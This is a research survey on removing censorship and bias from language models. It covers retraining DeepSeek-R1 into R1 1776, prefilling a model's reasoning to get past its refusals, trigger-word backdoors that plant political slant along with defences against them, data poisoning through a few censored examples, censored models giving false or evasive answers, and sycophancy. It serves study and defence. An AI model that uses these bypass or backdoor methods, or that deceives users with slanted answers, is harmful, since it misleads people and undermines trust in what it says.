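Pan and Xu also counted "completely inaccurate" answers, which lack the key components of a correct one. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to say that she is a journalist and was arrested. Some inaccurate answers disputed the question, such as one that said no official information identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Others left out the main point, such as an account of internet regulation that never mentioned the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites. Others were made up, including one model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese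 scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

About 22 percent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. BaiChuan's rate was only about 8 percent, but the model answered fewer than half the questions, so it had fewer chances to be wrong. A user who trains a model to stop refusing therefore also needs to check its accuracy, because the model will start answering questions it used to avoid.

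Neither measure detects an answer that includes the key facts but presents them in a flattering way. Underreported China's *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* gives an example from Alibaba's Qwen3. When a researcher asked about China's international reputation, the model followed internal principles that included focusing on China's achievements and avoiding criticism. When the researcher asked the same question about the United States, Kenya or Belgium, its principle was to be neutral and objective.

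| Form | Example | How to measure it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | Declining to explain what happened in Tiananmen Square | Count responses that contain refusal phrases |
| False denial or invention | Calling Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist | Count answers that contradict a list of established facts |
| Omission | Describing internet regulation without the Great Firewall | Count how many of the listed facts an answer mentions |
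| Favourable framing | Listing only achievements when asked about China's reputation | Compare with answers to the same question about other countries |

Counting only refusals can miss almost all of a model's censorship. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English questions that DeepSeek-R1 censors, after discarding any that three American models flagged as unsafe. R1 refused 2.7 percent outright and answered the other 97.3 percent with formulaic praise of China. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for instance, it replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times.

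The source of the censorship affects how easy it is to remove. If Chinese internet censorship had kept the facts out of a model's pretraining text, a user would have to teach the model those facts from scratch. If post-training taught the model to withhold facts it had already learned, a modest amount of fine-tuning might get it to state them.

Pan and Xu's results suggest that post-training plays a large part. Chinese models refused much more often than American ones even when asked in English, where missing Chinese text should matter less. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. ChatGLM, which refused least of the Chinese models, came out before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. Pan and Xu caution that their study is observational and that ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain why it refused less.

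### R1 1776

The AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a retrained version of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, in 2025. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* and *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* describe the procedure:

1. Human experts identified about 300 topics that China censors.
2. The team built a classifier that recognises text about those topics in several languages.
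3. The classifier picked out 40,000 sensitive prompts from users.
4. The team paired each prompt with a factual answer that included step-by-step reasoning.
5. They fine-tuned R1 on the pairs.

The written reasoning probably mattered a lot. R1 normally reasons at length before it answers, but it skips this step when it censors a question. Without any retraining, Naseh and colleagues started R1's reasoning with the words "Okay, the user is asking", repeating them if necessary, and R1 then fully answered 97.86 percent of the questions it had censored. Training on examples that begin with reasoning should teach the model to start reasoning without this help.

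Training needn't cost much. If the 40,000 examples averaged 1,500 tokens and the team trained on them three times, the computation would take about 28 GPU-hours by the formula given earlier and cost less than $60. It takes so little because only 37 billion of R1's parameters process each token. Memory is the bigger problem. At 16 bytes per parameter, full fine-tuning needs about 10.7 terabytes, or at least 134 H100s. Finding the prompts and writing reliable answers in many languages probably took more effort than the training.

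Perplexity's information page for the model, *R1 1776*, reports two kinds of test. The company assembled more than 1,000 examples in several languages, and had human annotators and AI judges assess how likely the model was to evade a question or give a sanitised answer. It also ran reasoning and mathematics benchmarks, on which R1 1776 performed about as well as the original model. However, the first test measures willingness to answer, which does not guarantee that the answers are correct.

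### What outside tests found

R1 1776 censored none of its answers to Naseh and colleagues' 10,030 questions, whereas the original R1 still refused 215 when the researchers started its reasoning for it.

R1 1776 did worse on accuracy. For 600 of the questions, the researchers asked two OpenAI models whether R1 1776's answer was more factually accurate than that of the original R1 with its reasoning started for it. GPT-4.1 chose the original's answer 58 percent of the time, and o3 did so 62.5 percent of the time. In one example, R1 1776 said that the dissident Qin Yongmin was a student leader in the 1989 protests and co-wrote Charter 08, a manifesto for democracy. GPT-4.1 judged both claims false.

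These are preferences between pairs of answers, so they don't show how often either model is wrong. R1 1776 could be right nearly every time and still lose most comparisons because of small slips. But the result is a reason not to assume that an uncensored answer is reliable. One possible cause of the result is that some training answers contained details R1 had never learned, which would teach it to state details confidently whether or not it knew them.

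For someone who only wants R1 to answer questions about China, supplying the first words of its reasoning takes less work than retraining and may give better answers. But it has to be done for every prompt. Because the censorship stays in the weights, it can reappear in any application that omits those words. The method also depends on the model showing its reasoning in a known format.

A second outside test got its topics from the model instead of using a fixed list of questions. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, wrote the beginning of a model's reasoning so that it would go on to list topics it must not discuss. They then asked for help with each topic, counted it as forbidden if the model refused at least half the time, and used it to prompt for more topics. This method can find restrictions that nobody thought to put in a benchmark.

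The 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776, which Perplexity had made from a smaller DeepSeek model, passed when tested with the method at the normal 16-bit precision. But with its weights stored in 8 bits to save memory, the model refused to discuss ten groups of topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, all of which the 16-bit version answered. It skipped its reasoning and declined to explain Tiananmen Square, just as DeepSeek's model does. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had evaluated a 16-bit version and then served customers an 8-bit one. The company had fixed this by April 8, 2025.

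Rounding may explain why the censorship came back. Suppose 8-bit storage can represent values only in steps of 0.01, and fine-tuning has moved a weight from 0.500 to 0.504. Both values round to 0.50, so the change disappears. Fine-tuning often makes small changes to many weights, and rounding could undo enough of them to bring back the censorship while leaving the model's general abilities mostly intact. Anyone who compresses a retrained model should therefore test the compressed version.

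Naseh and colleagues also got their R1 1776 answers through Perplexity's service and saw no censorship. They may have used the service after the fix, or the full-size model may be less sensitive to rounding.

### How much slant survives other kinds of retraining

Most companies that build on a Chinese model want it to speak another language or do a particular job, and aren't trying to remove its politics. China Media Project's *Guided Intelligence*, which Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency published in February 2026, examines what happens to the censorship in such cases. The researchers tested models from ten companies, including Chinese developers and firms that had adapted their models. Underreported China quotes the report as saying that none "were completely free of Chinese information guidance".

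Abeja, a Japanese company, built its model on Qwen2.5 and received government funding to develop AI for Japanese users. The model eventually answered in Chinese when asked in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang. Its answers included both the allegations of abuse and the Chinese government's denials, and one stated an inclination to support Beijing's official position. NurAI, a Malaysian assistant for Muslim users built on DeepSeek-V3, gave balanced answers to some questions in English but seemed to revert to DeepSeek's positions when users wrote in Chinese or made typing errors.

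By the report's strict standard, one slanted answer is enough to show that a company's models aren't completely free of guidance. The report also used only three trials per question, too few to estimate how often the slant appears. Most importantly, Abeja and NurAI had trained their models for purposes other than removing political slant. Their results show that the slant can survive a change of language or subject, which is unsurprising if the new data never contradict it. They provide little evidence about whether a developer who targets the slant, as Perplexity did, can remove it.

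Some untargeted training does help. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on examples of honesty unrelated to China. In these examples, an assistant either answered truthfully despite instructions that encouraged deception or admitted that it had deceived the user earlier in the conversation.

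They tested the models on 90 questions about 12 censored topics and checked the responses against more than 1,500 facts drawn from an American model's answers. They asked each question ten times and counted a fact as recovered if the responses stated it correctly more often than they contradicted it. The eight-billion-parameter model recovered 26 percent of the facts before honesty training and 73 percent after it. Since the honesty training data contained none of these facts, the model must have learned them earlier.

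Recovering 73 percent of the facts is encouraging for a user who can't list every censored topic, but the figure pools ten attempts, so a typical answer may contain fewer. Casademunt and colleagues also chose questions that Qwen sometimes answered truthfully over ones it always refused, so they knew it could produce the facts. No technique they tried eliminated false answers.

Fine-tuning on Alpaca, the general instruction dataset used in the backdoor experiments, also made the models more truthful about China. When the researchers kept Alpaca's questions but replaced the answers with DeepSeek's, honesty fell. So it is worth checking which model wrote the answers in a public instruction dataset, even if none of the questions are political.

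They didn't fine-tune any of the largest models, but they tried two prompting methods on DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, whose honesty scores started below 30 out of 100. One method put 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions into the prompt. The other had the model continue a transcript in which an "Unbiased AI" corrects a censored one. Both methods greatly increased the number of true facts in the answers and reduced refusals and falsehoods, so large models also contain much of the information they leave out. Whether honesty training would work as well on large models remains untested.

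The censored models were also good at spotting their own falsehoods. When the researchers presented an answer as another model's work and asked whether it was accurate, the Qwen models did nearly as well as GPT-4.1 mini. After retraining, a user could have a model check its own answers, then train it further on corrected versions of any it flags.

### Training a different model on the outputs

Distillation avoids the inherited weights by training a different model, the student, to imitate a Chinese model's answers. In the research that Albergotti reported in July 2026, CTGT distilled DeepSeek V4 Flash into a student intended for financial work. To test whether the student had inherited the censorship, the company used 152 pairs of questions and had four AI models from different American laboratories grade the answers. Unlike the DeepSeek model, the student answered that the evidence showed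 China had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". CTGT concluded that the censorship hadn't carried over.

The student starts with its own weights, so it can inherit only what it learns from the teacher's answers. An explanation of how to price an option, for example, contains nothing about Xinjiang. The seemingly unrelated number lists described earlier did train a model to speak German, but only because the teacher and student had started from the same weights. Distilling into a model from another family should prevent this kind of hidden transfer.

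If the answers themselves contain censorship, however, the student learns it from very few examples. Naseh and colleagues added censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 reasoning examples and trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on the mixture. With 30 such answers, the model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and some of the censorship spread to other political topics. Its scores on maths and science hardly changed. In a separate run with only ten Taiwan examples, all answered with the same standard refusal, the model censored its answers to 98.5 percent of the Taiwan questions. Anyone distilling a Chinese model should therefore filter out political questions first or replace the teacher's answers to them.

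DeepSeek's own distilled models provide mixed evidence. The company trained six Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, and Naseh and colleagues found that these models censored at most 0.3 percent of the 10,030 questions. Casademunt and colleagues found that the largest, a 70-billion-parameter model based on Llama, made false statements much less often than R1. But when Rager and colleagues searched the same model for forbidden topics, it refused requests about Taiwan, human rights, protests and many other subjects. Their method looks for refusals, so it will find more of them than a fixed set of questions does. Prompt formatting may also have mattered, since anything that starts the model's reasoning tends to switch off the censorship.

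CTGT's result covers one teacher and one student and doesn't establish why the censorship failed to transfer. The company also sells distilled models, though it says none are distilled from Chinese models. Distillation may also lose some of the teacher's skills, because the student has to learn them again. CTGT's models scored well on financial reasoning, but far below Moonshot's Kimi models.

### Slant that depends on a topic or phrase

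An attacker can also plant a slant that appears only in response to certain prompts. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) studied a malicious developer who controls the whole fine-tuning process. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to speak well or badly of abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. In some attacks any question about the subject set off the slant, while others also required particular words in the prompt, such as "lorry" or "btw".

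An AI judge rated the negativity of each answer from 0 to 1. The original model averaged 0.13, and the most effective attack, which responded to the subject alone, reached 0.53. Positive slants barely worked. The best lowered the score only to 0.10, probably because the model was already so positive.

They then tried two defences that don't require the trigger. The first, CROW, fine-tunes the model so that its internal activity changes more smoothly from layer to layer, on the theory that triggers cause unusual jumps. It reduced many of the slants but was fairly ineffective against the strongest negative attack, and it substantially lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In some cases where the attacker had planted a positive slant, CROW left the model more negative than it had been originally.

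The second defence, CleanGen, doesn't change the model's weights. It runs a clean model alongside the suspect one, and when the suspect model gives a token a much higher probability than the clean model does, CleanGen uses the clean model's token instead. This removed more of the slant with almost no loss on MMLU, but it requires memory for two models.

The comparison favours CleanGen because its clean model was the same Llama model before the attack. A user who had that clean model could run it instead. In practice, the second model would probably be different or weaker, and it would have to share the suspect model's vocabulary for a simple token-by-token comparison. It would also need to be free of the same slant, so another Chinese model might be a poor choice for detecting pro-Beijing answers.

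CrowdStrike found that how often DeepSeek-R1 writes insecure code also depends on context. The share of vulnerable programs rose from 19 to 27.2 percent when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suspected a side effect of training, but there are explanations that are even more innocent.

One possible explanation is luck. CrowdStrike ran 50 tasks five times for each description of the customer, so 27.2 percent means 68 vulnerable programs out of 250, compared with 47 or 48 at the baseline rate. If the programs are independent, chance would produce a gap that large about once in 1,000 tries. But CrowdStrike tested 121 descriptions, and the probability that at least one would show such a gap by chance is about one in ten. That is the relevant probability if CrowdStrike highlighted Tibet because its figure stood out. Later studies by Booz Allen Hamilton and Hirundo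 found similar gaps in other Chinese models, so luck is a less convincing explanation for the overall pattern.

Another possibility is that any irrelevant detail distracts the model. Hirundo's test helps rule this out for Qwen3-Coder, because both versions of the prompt named a customer, one an American defence contractor and the other a Chinese one. A third possibility is that the model learned to associate certain places or organisations with less careful code from ordinary text, without any political training.

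Whatever the cause, training on political questions may not fix the code. Training on accurate answers about Tibet penalises false statements about Tibet, but it doesn't directly penalise a missing password check in a program for a Tibetan customer. A more direct remedy would be to take coding tasks with secure solutions, name a wide variety of customers in the prompts, and keep each task's solution the same. The model would then learn that the customer's identity shouldn't affect the quality of the code.

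### Who decides what is unbiased

Much of the evidence for successful removal relies on American models as judges. Naseh and colleagues measured neutrality by asking GPT-4.1 whether R1 1776's answers or the original R1's were closer to those of OpenAI's o3-mini-high. The original R1's were closer 70 percent of the time. But if o3-mini-high is slanted, answers with the same slant will score as more neutral. Casademunt and colleagues also took their list of facts from an American model, though they had a second American model, from Google, verify it.

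American models have slants too. *The political preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) gave political orientation tests to 24 chat models, and most scored left of centre. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and rated how favourable the descriptions were. The ratings differed between Chinese, Russian, Arabic and Western models, and American models also differed from one another on progressive values.

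Even some American models are more favourable to Beijing when asked in Chinese. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, describes a *Nature* study that put the same political questions to models in Chinese and English. GPT-4o's answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese 84 percent of the time, and Claude Opus's 88 percent of the time. The researchers traced this partly to Chinese state media in training data.

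Osmonbekov also describes tests by Meta's Oversight Board, which asked ten models, one of them from DeepSeek, for political material such as flyers criticising a leader. On average the models refused 34 percent of requests about countries that restrict political speech and 14 percent of those about freer countries. Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight American model, wrote every flyer requested against Donald Trump and King Charles but none against Xi Jinping. Replacing a Chinese model with an American one therefore won't necessarily remove the problem, and someone using Llama might also want to retrain it.

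The same techniques can introduce a slant as easily as they remove one. Rozado used modest amounts of fine-tuning data to move models to chosen positions on the political spectrum. In the *Nature* study, training Llama 2 13B on 6,400 news items scripted by the Chinese state made its answers more favourable to Beijing nearly 80 percent of the time. A company that retrains a model to be "unbiased" makes similar choices about which topics to include and what the answers should say, and its customers usually can't see those choices.

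The difficulty is smaller for facts than for opinions. The claim that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist is false, and correcting it doesn't require taking a political side. Taiwan's proper status is politically disputed, so training a model to endorse Washington's position instead of Beijing's would replace one slant with another. For questions like that, the training answers can state the established facts, including that Taiwan has its own elected government and that Beijing claims the island, and attribute each view of its status to those who hold it. Publishing the prompts and answers would let other people check which claims the developer treated as fact and which as opinion.

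## Removing social and cognitive biases learned from public text

Accurate public text usually contradicts political censorship, so training on it can counter the censorship. Stereotypes are harder to remove this way because models learn them from public text. More of the same text reinforces them, so the user has to select, rebalance or rewrite the data first. Rebalanced data have sharply reduced bias in some image classifiers, but results with language models are much more mixed, and a better score on a bias test is often a poor predictor of how biased a model is in use.

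### Why more of the same text renews the bias

A social bias links a group of people with a trait or role, such as women with nursing. A cognitive bias is a systematic error of judgement like those psychologists find in people. In the framing effect, for example, a model recommends a treatment with a 90 percent survival rate but rejects one with a 10 percent mortality rate, although the two rates mean the same thing.

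Suppose public text about doctors uses "he" 80 percent of the time and "she" 20 percent. If the model gives "he" a probability of p, the average training step changes its score for "he" in proportion to 0.8 − p. A model that has learned the pattern has p = 0.8, so training on more of this text doesn't change p on average. If the user has lowered p to 0.5, the difference is 0.3, and training on ordinary text pushes the model back towards the stereotype.

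*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured stereotypes in more than 780 checkpoints using two tests, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Both tests use paired sentences, such as one that calls Italians lazy and one that calls them diligent. The stereotype score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, so 50 percent means no overall preference. In the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the score rose most sharply during the first 7 percent of pretraining and then changed little. The model also tended to prefer a stereotype more strongly if the words in it appeared together more often in the training corpus.

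Switching to another public corpus doesn't reliably reduce bias. Yahia and colleagues compared models trained on different mixtures of two corpora, and their StereoSet scores ranged only from 61.0 to 63.5 percent. Keeping just the 10 percent of documents that a quality filter rated highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points with one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 with another. These differences may be due to chance, since ten runs of a smaller model that differed only in their random starting point varied by 3.9 points.

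### Counterfactual data augmentation

The best-known way to rewrite the data is counterfactual data augmentation (CDA). For gender, it works as follows:

1. Make a list of word pairs, such as he/she and father/mother.
2. Find sentences in a public corpus that contain these words, and swap each word for its partner.
3. Add the swapped sentences to the originals.
4. Continue training the model on the result.

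*An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) gives the example of replacing "he" with "she" in "the doctor went to the room and he grabbed the syringe". If 80 of 100 sentences about doctors use "he" and 20 use "she", adding the swapped versions gives 200 sentences with 100 of each pronoun. Training on these pushes the model's probability of "he" towards 0.5.

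A one-sided version of CDA trains only on the swapped sentences. In this example, 80 percent of those would contain "she", so enough training would reverse the stereotype. Another variant randomly replaces some sentences with their swapped versions. Replacing each sentence with probability one half balances the pronouns on average without doubling the text.

Swapping words mechanically can produce nonsense. "Her" corresponds to both "him" and "his", so a crude list turns "she lost her keys" into "he lost him keys". Other swaps produce sentences that are grammatical but false, such as one in which a king gives birth to an heir. Meade and colleagues also used CDA for religion, with pairs such as church/mosque, which would turn the Church of England into the Mosque of England. In French, changing a female nurse into a male one also requires changing the article and any adjectives. Researchers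 have built versions of CDA that make these grammatical changes, which a word list alone can't do.

Poor sentences can make the model worse at language in general. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by having Llama-3-8B-Instruct rewrite each swapped sentence with more context. They then discarded the 30 percent of rewrites whose meaning was least certain to the model they were retraining. The table compares plain CDA with their version on two older models. The language score is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a meaningful sentence to a meaningless one.

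| Model | Training | Stereotype score (50 is neutral) | Language score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | None | 60.0 | 79.9 |
| BERT | Plain CDA | 58.6 | 68.4 |
| BERT | CDA with rewriting | 57.8 | 78.7 |
| GPT-2 | None | 63.2 | 77.5 |
| GPT-2 | Plain CDA | 57.3 | 69.6 |
| GPT-2 | CDA with rewriting | 56.1 | 75.3 |

Rewriting recovered most of the lost language ability, but the stereotype scores were only about a point better than with plain CDA. Parihar and colleagues also tested Llama-3.2-1B, whose stereotype score fell during the first 25 passes through the data and then levelled off. Anyone who uses this method should check the rewritten sentences, because the model that writes them may add its own stereotypes.

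Swapping can also work during pretraining. In *Rewriting History* (2025), swapping pronouns in pretraining documents that mention stereotyped professions reduced gender bias in both sizes of model tested. But swapping can overcorrect. In *Pythia* (2023), a similar change late in pretraining gave a 6.9-billion-parameter model a preference for sentences that contradict the stereotype. Anyone using CDA should therefore measure bias during training and stop when it is low enough.

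### Whether pretraining or fine-tuning determines the bias

Whether a user with a modest budget can do much about a bias depends on whether fine-tuning data can override what the model learned in pretraining. If it can, a small, carefully chosen dataset may be enough. The results of three studies often cited on this question seem to conflict.

*Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda et al., 2022) tested whether reducing a model's bias before fine-tuning reduces it afterwards. The researchers fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to identify people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. The classifier was 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon's biography as a female surgeon's. Weakening the model's association between pronouns and occupations before fine-tuning left that ratio about the same. Even a model fine-tuned without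 any pretraining had similar gender gaps across occupations.

The fine-tuning data explained much more. A 10 percent increase in the share of women's biographies within an occupation was associated with a 6.5 percent increase in the classifier's success rate on women relative to men. Reducing the pretrained model's bias as much as the editing had for nurses was associated with only a 0.5 percent change. In a second task, detecting toxic comments on Wikipedia, the pretrained model's bias mattered more, but the fine-tuning data still mattered most.

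However, when Steed and colleagues balanced the number of men's and women's biographies in each occupation, the gaps hardly changed. In the toxicity task, they deleted every comment containing terms such as "gay". This removed the usual pattern of bias from a model with no pretraining, but the pretrained model kept it, presumably because it had already learned how people use those words online. So pretraining still mattered, even though editing its effects before fine-tuning achieved little.

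In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) got better results from rebalancing in image models. They pretrained a model to tell men from women, then fine-tuned it on 1,024 photographs to recognise other features. For four of 11 features, the model ended up more biased than models with less gendered pretraining. More data removed the difference, but the amount needed ranged from about 512 photographs for earrings to about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

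They then changed the mix of photographs used to fine-tune a public model called MoCo. At first, women made up 20 percent of the people with bags under their eyes in the photographs, and the classifier's false-alarm rate was 46 percentage points higher for men than for women. Raising women's share to 30 percent cut the gap to 27 points with no loss of accuracy. Raising it to 40 percent cut the gap to 5 points, but accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Giving more weight to existing photographs instead of collecting new ones also narrowed the gap, but by less.

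Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied 32 cognitive biases. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, three times for each pairing. They then scored every resulting model on the 32 biases and compared whether scores were more similar between models with the same pretraining or models with the same instruction data.

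The models grouped mainly by pretraining. On a measure of how well groups separate, where 1 is perfect and 0 means they overlap, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. Llama 2 and Mistral models fine-tuned by other people showed the same pattern. But 0.104 is a low score, so the groups overlapped heavily. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the pretraining text.

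Fine-tuning also mattered, because some of the biases hardly existed before it. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50 after its original fine-tuning, while OLMo went from 0.04 to −0.32. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the two models' fine-tuning datasets, most versions of each model were still biased in the same direction as after the original fine-tuning. So fine-tuning brought out the bias, but the pretrained model largely determined its direction.

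### How far the findings agree

The studies are easier to reconcile if fine-tuning mainly changes the behaviour its examples cover. The biographies and photographs were labelled examples of the task the researchers tested, so they strongly influenced the result. Tulu-2 and Flan are general instruction sets, not designed to correct framing effects or belief bias. Swapping them shows that ordinary fine-tuning leaves much of a model's bias pattern in place, but it doesn't show that targeted data would fail.

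One possible reason rebalancing worked for photographs but not for biographies is that equal numbers of men and women still leave other differences in the text. A classifier can use words such as "mother", or differences in how male and female surgeons describe their work. Similarly, *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023) reports that strong evidence of bias remained in two datasets after the training data was reweighted to weaken misleading word patterns. Some models trained from scratch on reweighted data were also biased, so pretraining can't have been the only cause.

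Mitigation before fine-tuning can also help. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) first fine-tuned a model with an objective that penalised bias, then fine-tuned it for another task without that penalty. Some of the benefit carried over. The first stage trained the model itself, whereas Steed and colleagues only edited a model's word representations, which may explain the difference in results.

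Newer research supports the view that stereotypes come largely from pretraining. Yahia and colleagues blurred the word naming a group, which weakened a model's preference for the stereotype, and then restored parts of the model's internal activity. Activity from the base model restored the preference in the post-trained model about as well as the post-trained model's own activity did, and vice versa. Post-training changed the strength of individual stereotypes somewhat. Stereotyping by profession, for example, rose 14.1 percent in OLMo 2 and fell 8.9 percent in Llama 3.2.

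*Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that the locations of bias-related neurons barely changed across eight post-training checkpoints of a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) shows that a model can change without losing its stereotypes. When asked to write about a person of unspecified gender, post-trained models chose women more often in all kinds of occupations, but the differences between occupations remained.

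Other biases come mostly from post-training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) found that base models almost never changed their answers in response to misleading cues that can cause sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Post-training made the internal signal behind this behaviour three to five times stronger. To remove sycophancy, a user could therefore redo the base model's post-training with different data, but that is unlikely to remove stereotypes.

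Targeted data for a cognitive bias could resemble CDA. To counter the framing effect, a user could write each medical decision twice, once with survival rates and once with mortality rates, and give both versions the same answer. Itzhak and colleagues didn't test this, so it's unclear whether it would carry over to other kinds of decisions.

### Conflicting scores in early tests

Meade and colleagues compared five debiasing methods on small models that are now several generations old. For CDA, they continued pretraining on swapped sentences from English Wikipedia. Besides StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, they used SEAT, which measures how close a model's internal representations of groups are to those of concepts. A SEAT score of 0 means no bias. The table gives GPT-2's scores before and after CDA.

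| Bias targeted | SEAT (0 is neutral) | StereoSet (50% is neutral) | CrowS-Pairs (50% is neutral) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | 0.11 → 0.48 | 62.7% → 64.0% | 56.9% → 56.9% |
| Race | 0.45 → 0.14 | 58.9% → 57.3% | 59.7% → 60.7% |
| Religion | 0.38 → 0.14 | 63.3% → 63.6% | 62.9% → 51.4% |

CDA didn't improve all three scores for any of the biases, so a researcher who ran only one test could have called it a success or a failure, depending on the test. The largest CrowS-Pairs improvement was 11.4 percentage points, for religion, but that part of the test has only 105 examples, so the improvement is a change in just 12 of them.

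The gender version of CDA also made GPT-2 worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 30.2 to 35.3. BERT's equivalent measure improved slightly, perhaps because of the extra training on Wikipedia. CDA did little harm to either model's scores after further fine-tuning on language-understanding tasks. GPT-2 averaged 74.2 with CDA and 73.0 without it, while BERT averaged 77.5 with CDA and 77.7 without it.

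CDA made GPT-2's gender score on StereoSet slightly worse in this study, but Parihar and colleagues, who trained on news commentary, found that it improved the score by almost six points. The original GPT-2 had a language score of 91.0 in one study and 77.5 in the other, so the two teams evidently ran the test differently. Their figures are useful for before-and-after comparisons within each study, but not for ranking methods across studies.

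### Side effects in newer models

Reducing one bias can make others worse. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) used direct preference optimisation to reduce gender bias in Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Their data came from BBQ, a public set of multiple-choice questions about nine kinds of bias. In one question, parents choose between a male and a female preschool teacher, and the model must say which is good. Some versions include evidence about the teachers, while in others the correct answer is that nobody can tell.

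Researchers turned 3,847 gender questions into 7,694 pairs of better and worse answers and trained three models on them once. Overall accuracy improved for most kinds of bias, including ones the training hadn't covered. But when questions didn't give enough evidence to answer, all three models became significantly less accurate on physical appearance, and accuracy also fell on some questions about sexual orientation and disability.

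The mixed training data may be partly responsible. Half of the questions had enough evidence to choose a person, so the models learned to do that and may have become too willing to choose one on other questions. Lower accuracy on the ambiguous questions doesn't prove that stereotyping increased, because any choice of a person counts as wrong, even one that contradicts the stereotype. A user who trains on questions like these should include ambiguous ones about many groups, not only about gender.

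*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) found similar side effects with four other methods on ten models. Reducing one bias often increased another or made the model less coherent. Only one of the methods changed the weights, and none involved full retraining, so the results are less directly relevant to CDA, but they suggest that these side effects aren't limited to preference training.

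### Lower test scores and changed behaviour

A stereotype score of 50 percent doesn't mean that a model is unbiased. Meade and colleagues point out that a model choosing at random gets that score. So does one that strongly prefers the stereotype in half the pairs and the alternative in the other half. Many test sets also contain large numbers of ambiguous, unclear or nonsensical examples, according to *Textual Entailment is not a Better Bias Metric than Token Probability* (2025).

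These tests also measure something different from what most users care about. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) argues that older benchmarks don't resemble real conversations with chatbots and can't easily distinguish knowing a stereotype from acting on it. A model needs to know that most nurses are women to answer questions about the nursing workforce. That knowledge causes harm if it leads the model to rate a male applicant for a nursing job lower than an equally qualified woman.

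In the surgeon experiment, for example, editing RoBERTa lowered its measured bias without narrowing the gap in the finished classifier. Similarly, CDA with rewriting improved BERT's stereotype scores more than plain CDA did, but the two versions showed about the same amount of bias after fine-tuning on two practical tasks, including classifying biographies.

The wording of a test can also change the result. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), step-by-step reasoning had little effect on bias when models considered one group at a time, but it reinforced bias when they had to choose between groups. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) reports early evidence that models show less gender bias when a prompt looks like a bias test. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) warns that models can do well on questionnaires designed to measure sexism and racism in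 people and still behave harmfully in use.

A company that wants a model to screen job applications should test it on job applications. The company could submit the same application under men's and women's names, in the format it will use, and compare the decisions before and after retraining. If the model will rank applicants as well as rate them individually, the company needs to test both. The test applications should differ from those in the training data, since a model may learn to treat familiar examples equally without changing how it handles new ones.

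## Preserving performance during removal

Training that is strong enough to disable a backdoor can also damage useful skills, and measures that preserve those skills can preserve the backdoor too. For instance, when Cui and colleagues stopped replaying earlier data, their most durable backdoor weakened, but the model also got worse at its main task. In the experiments compared below, the removal step lowered scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, by between a fraction of a point and 12 points. Users can limit the damage by adjusting the learning rate, the amount and kind of text, and which weights they train.

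### Why skills and backdoors fade together

Changing a model's weights damages a reliable backdoor roughly in proportion to the square of the distance moved, and it damages well-learned skills in the same way. Suppose a model has two weights, and changing them by a and b raises the loss on useful tasks by 4a² + b² and the loss on the backdoor by a² + 4b². Changing both weights by 0.5 raises each loss by 1.25. Moving twice as far in the same direction quadruples both increases, so weakening the backdoor further this way damages the skills in proportion.

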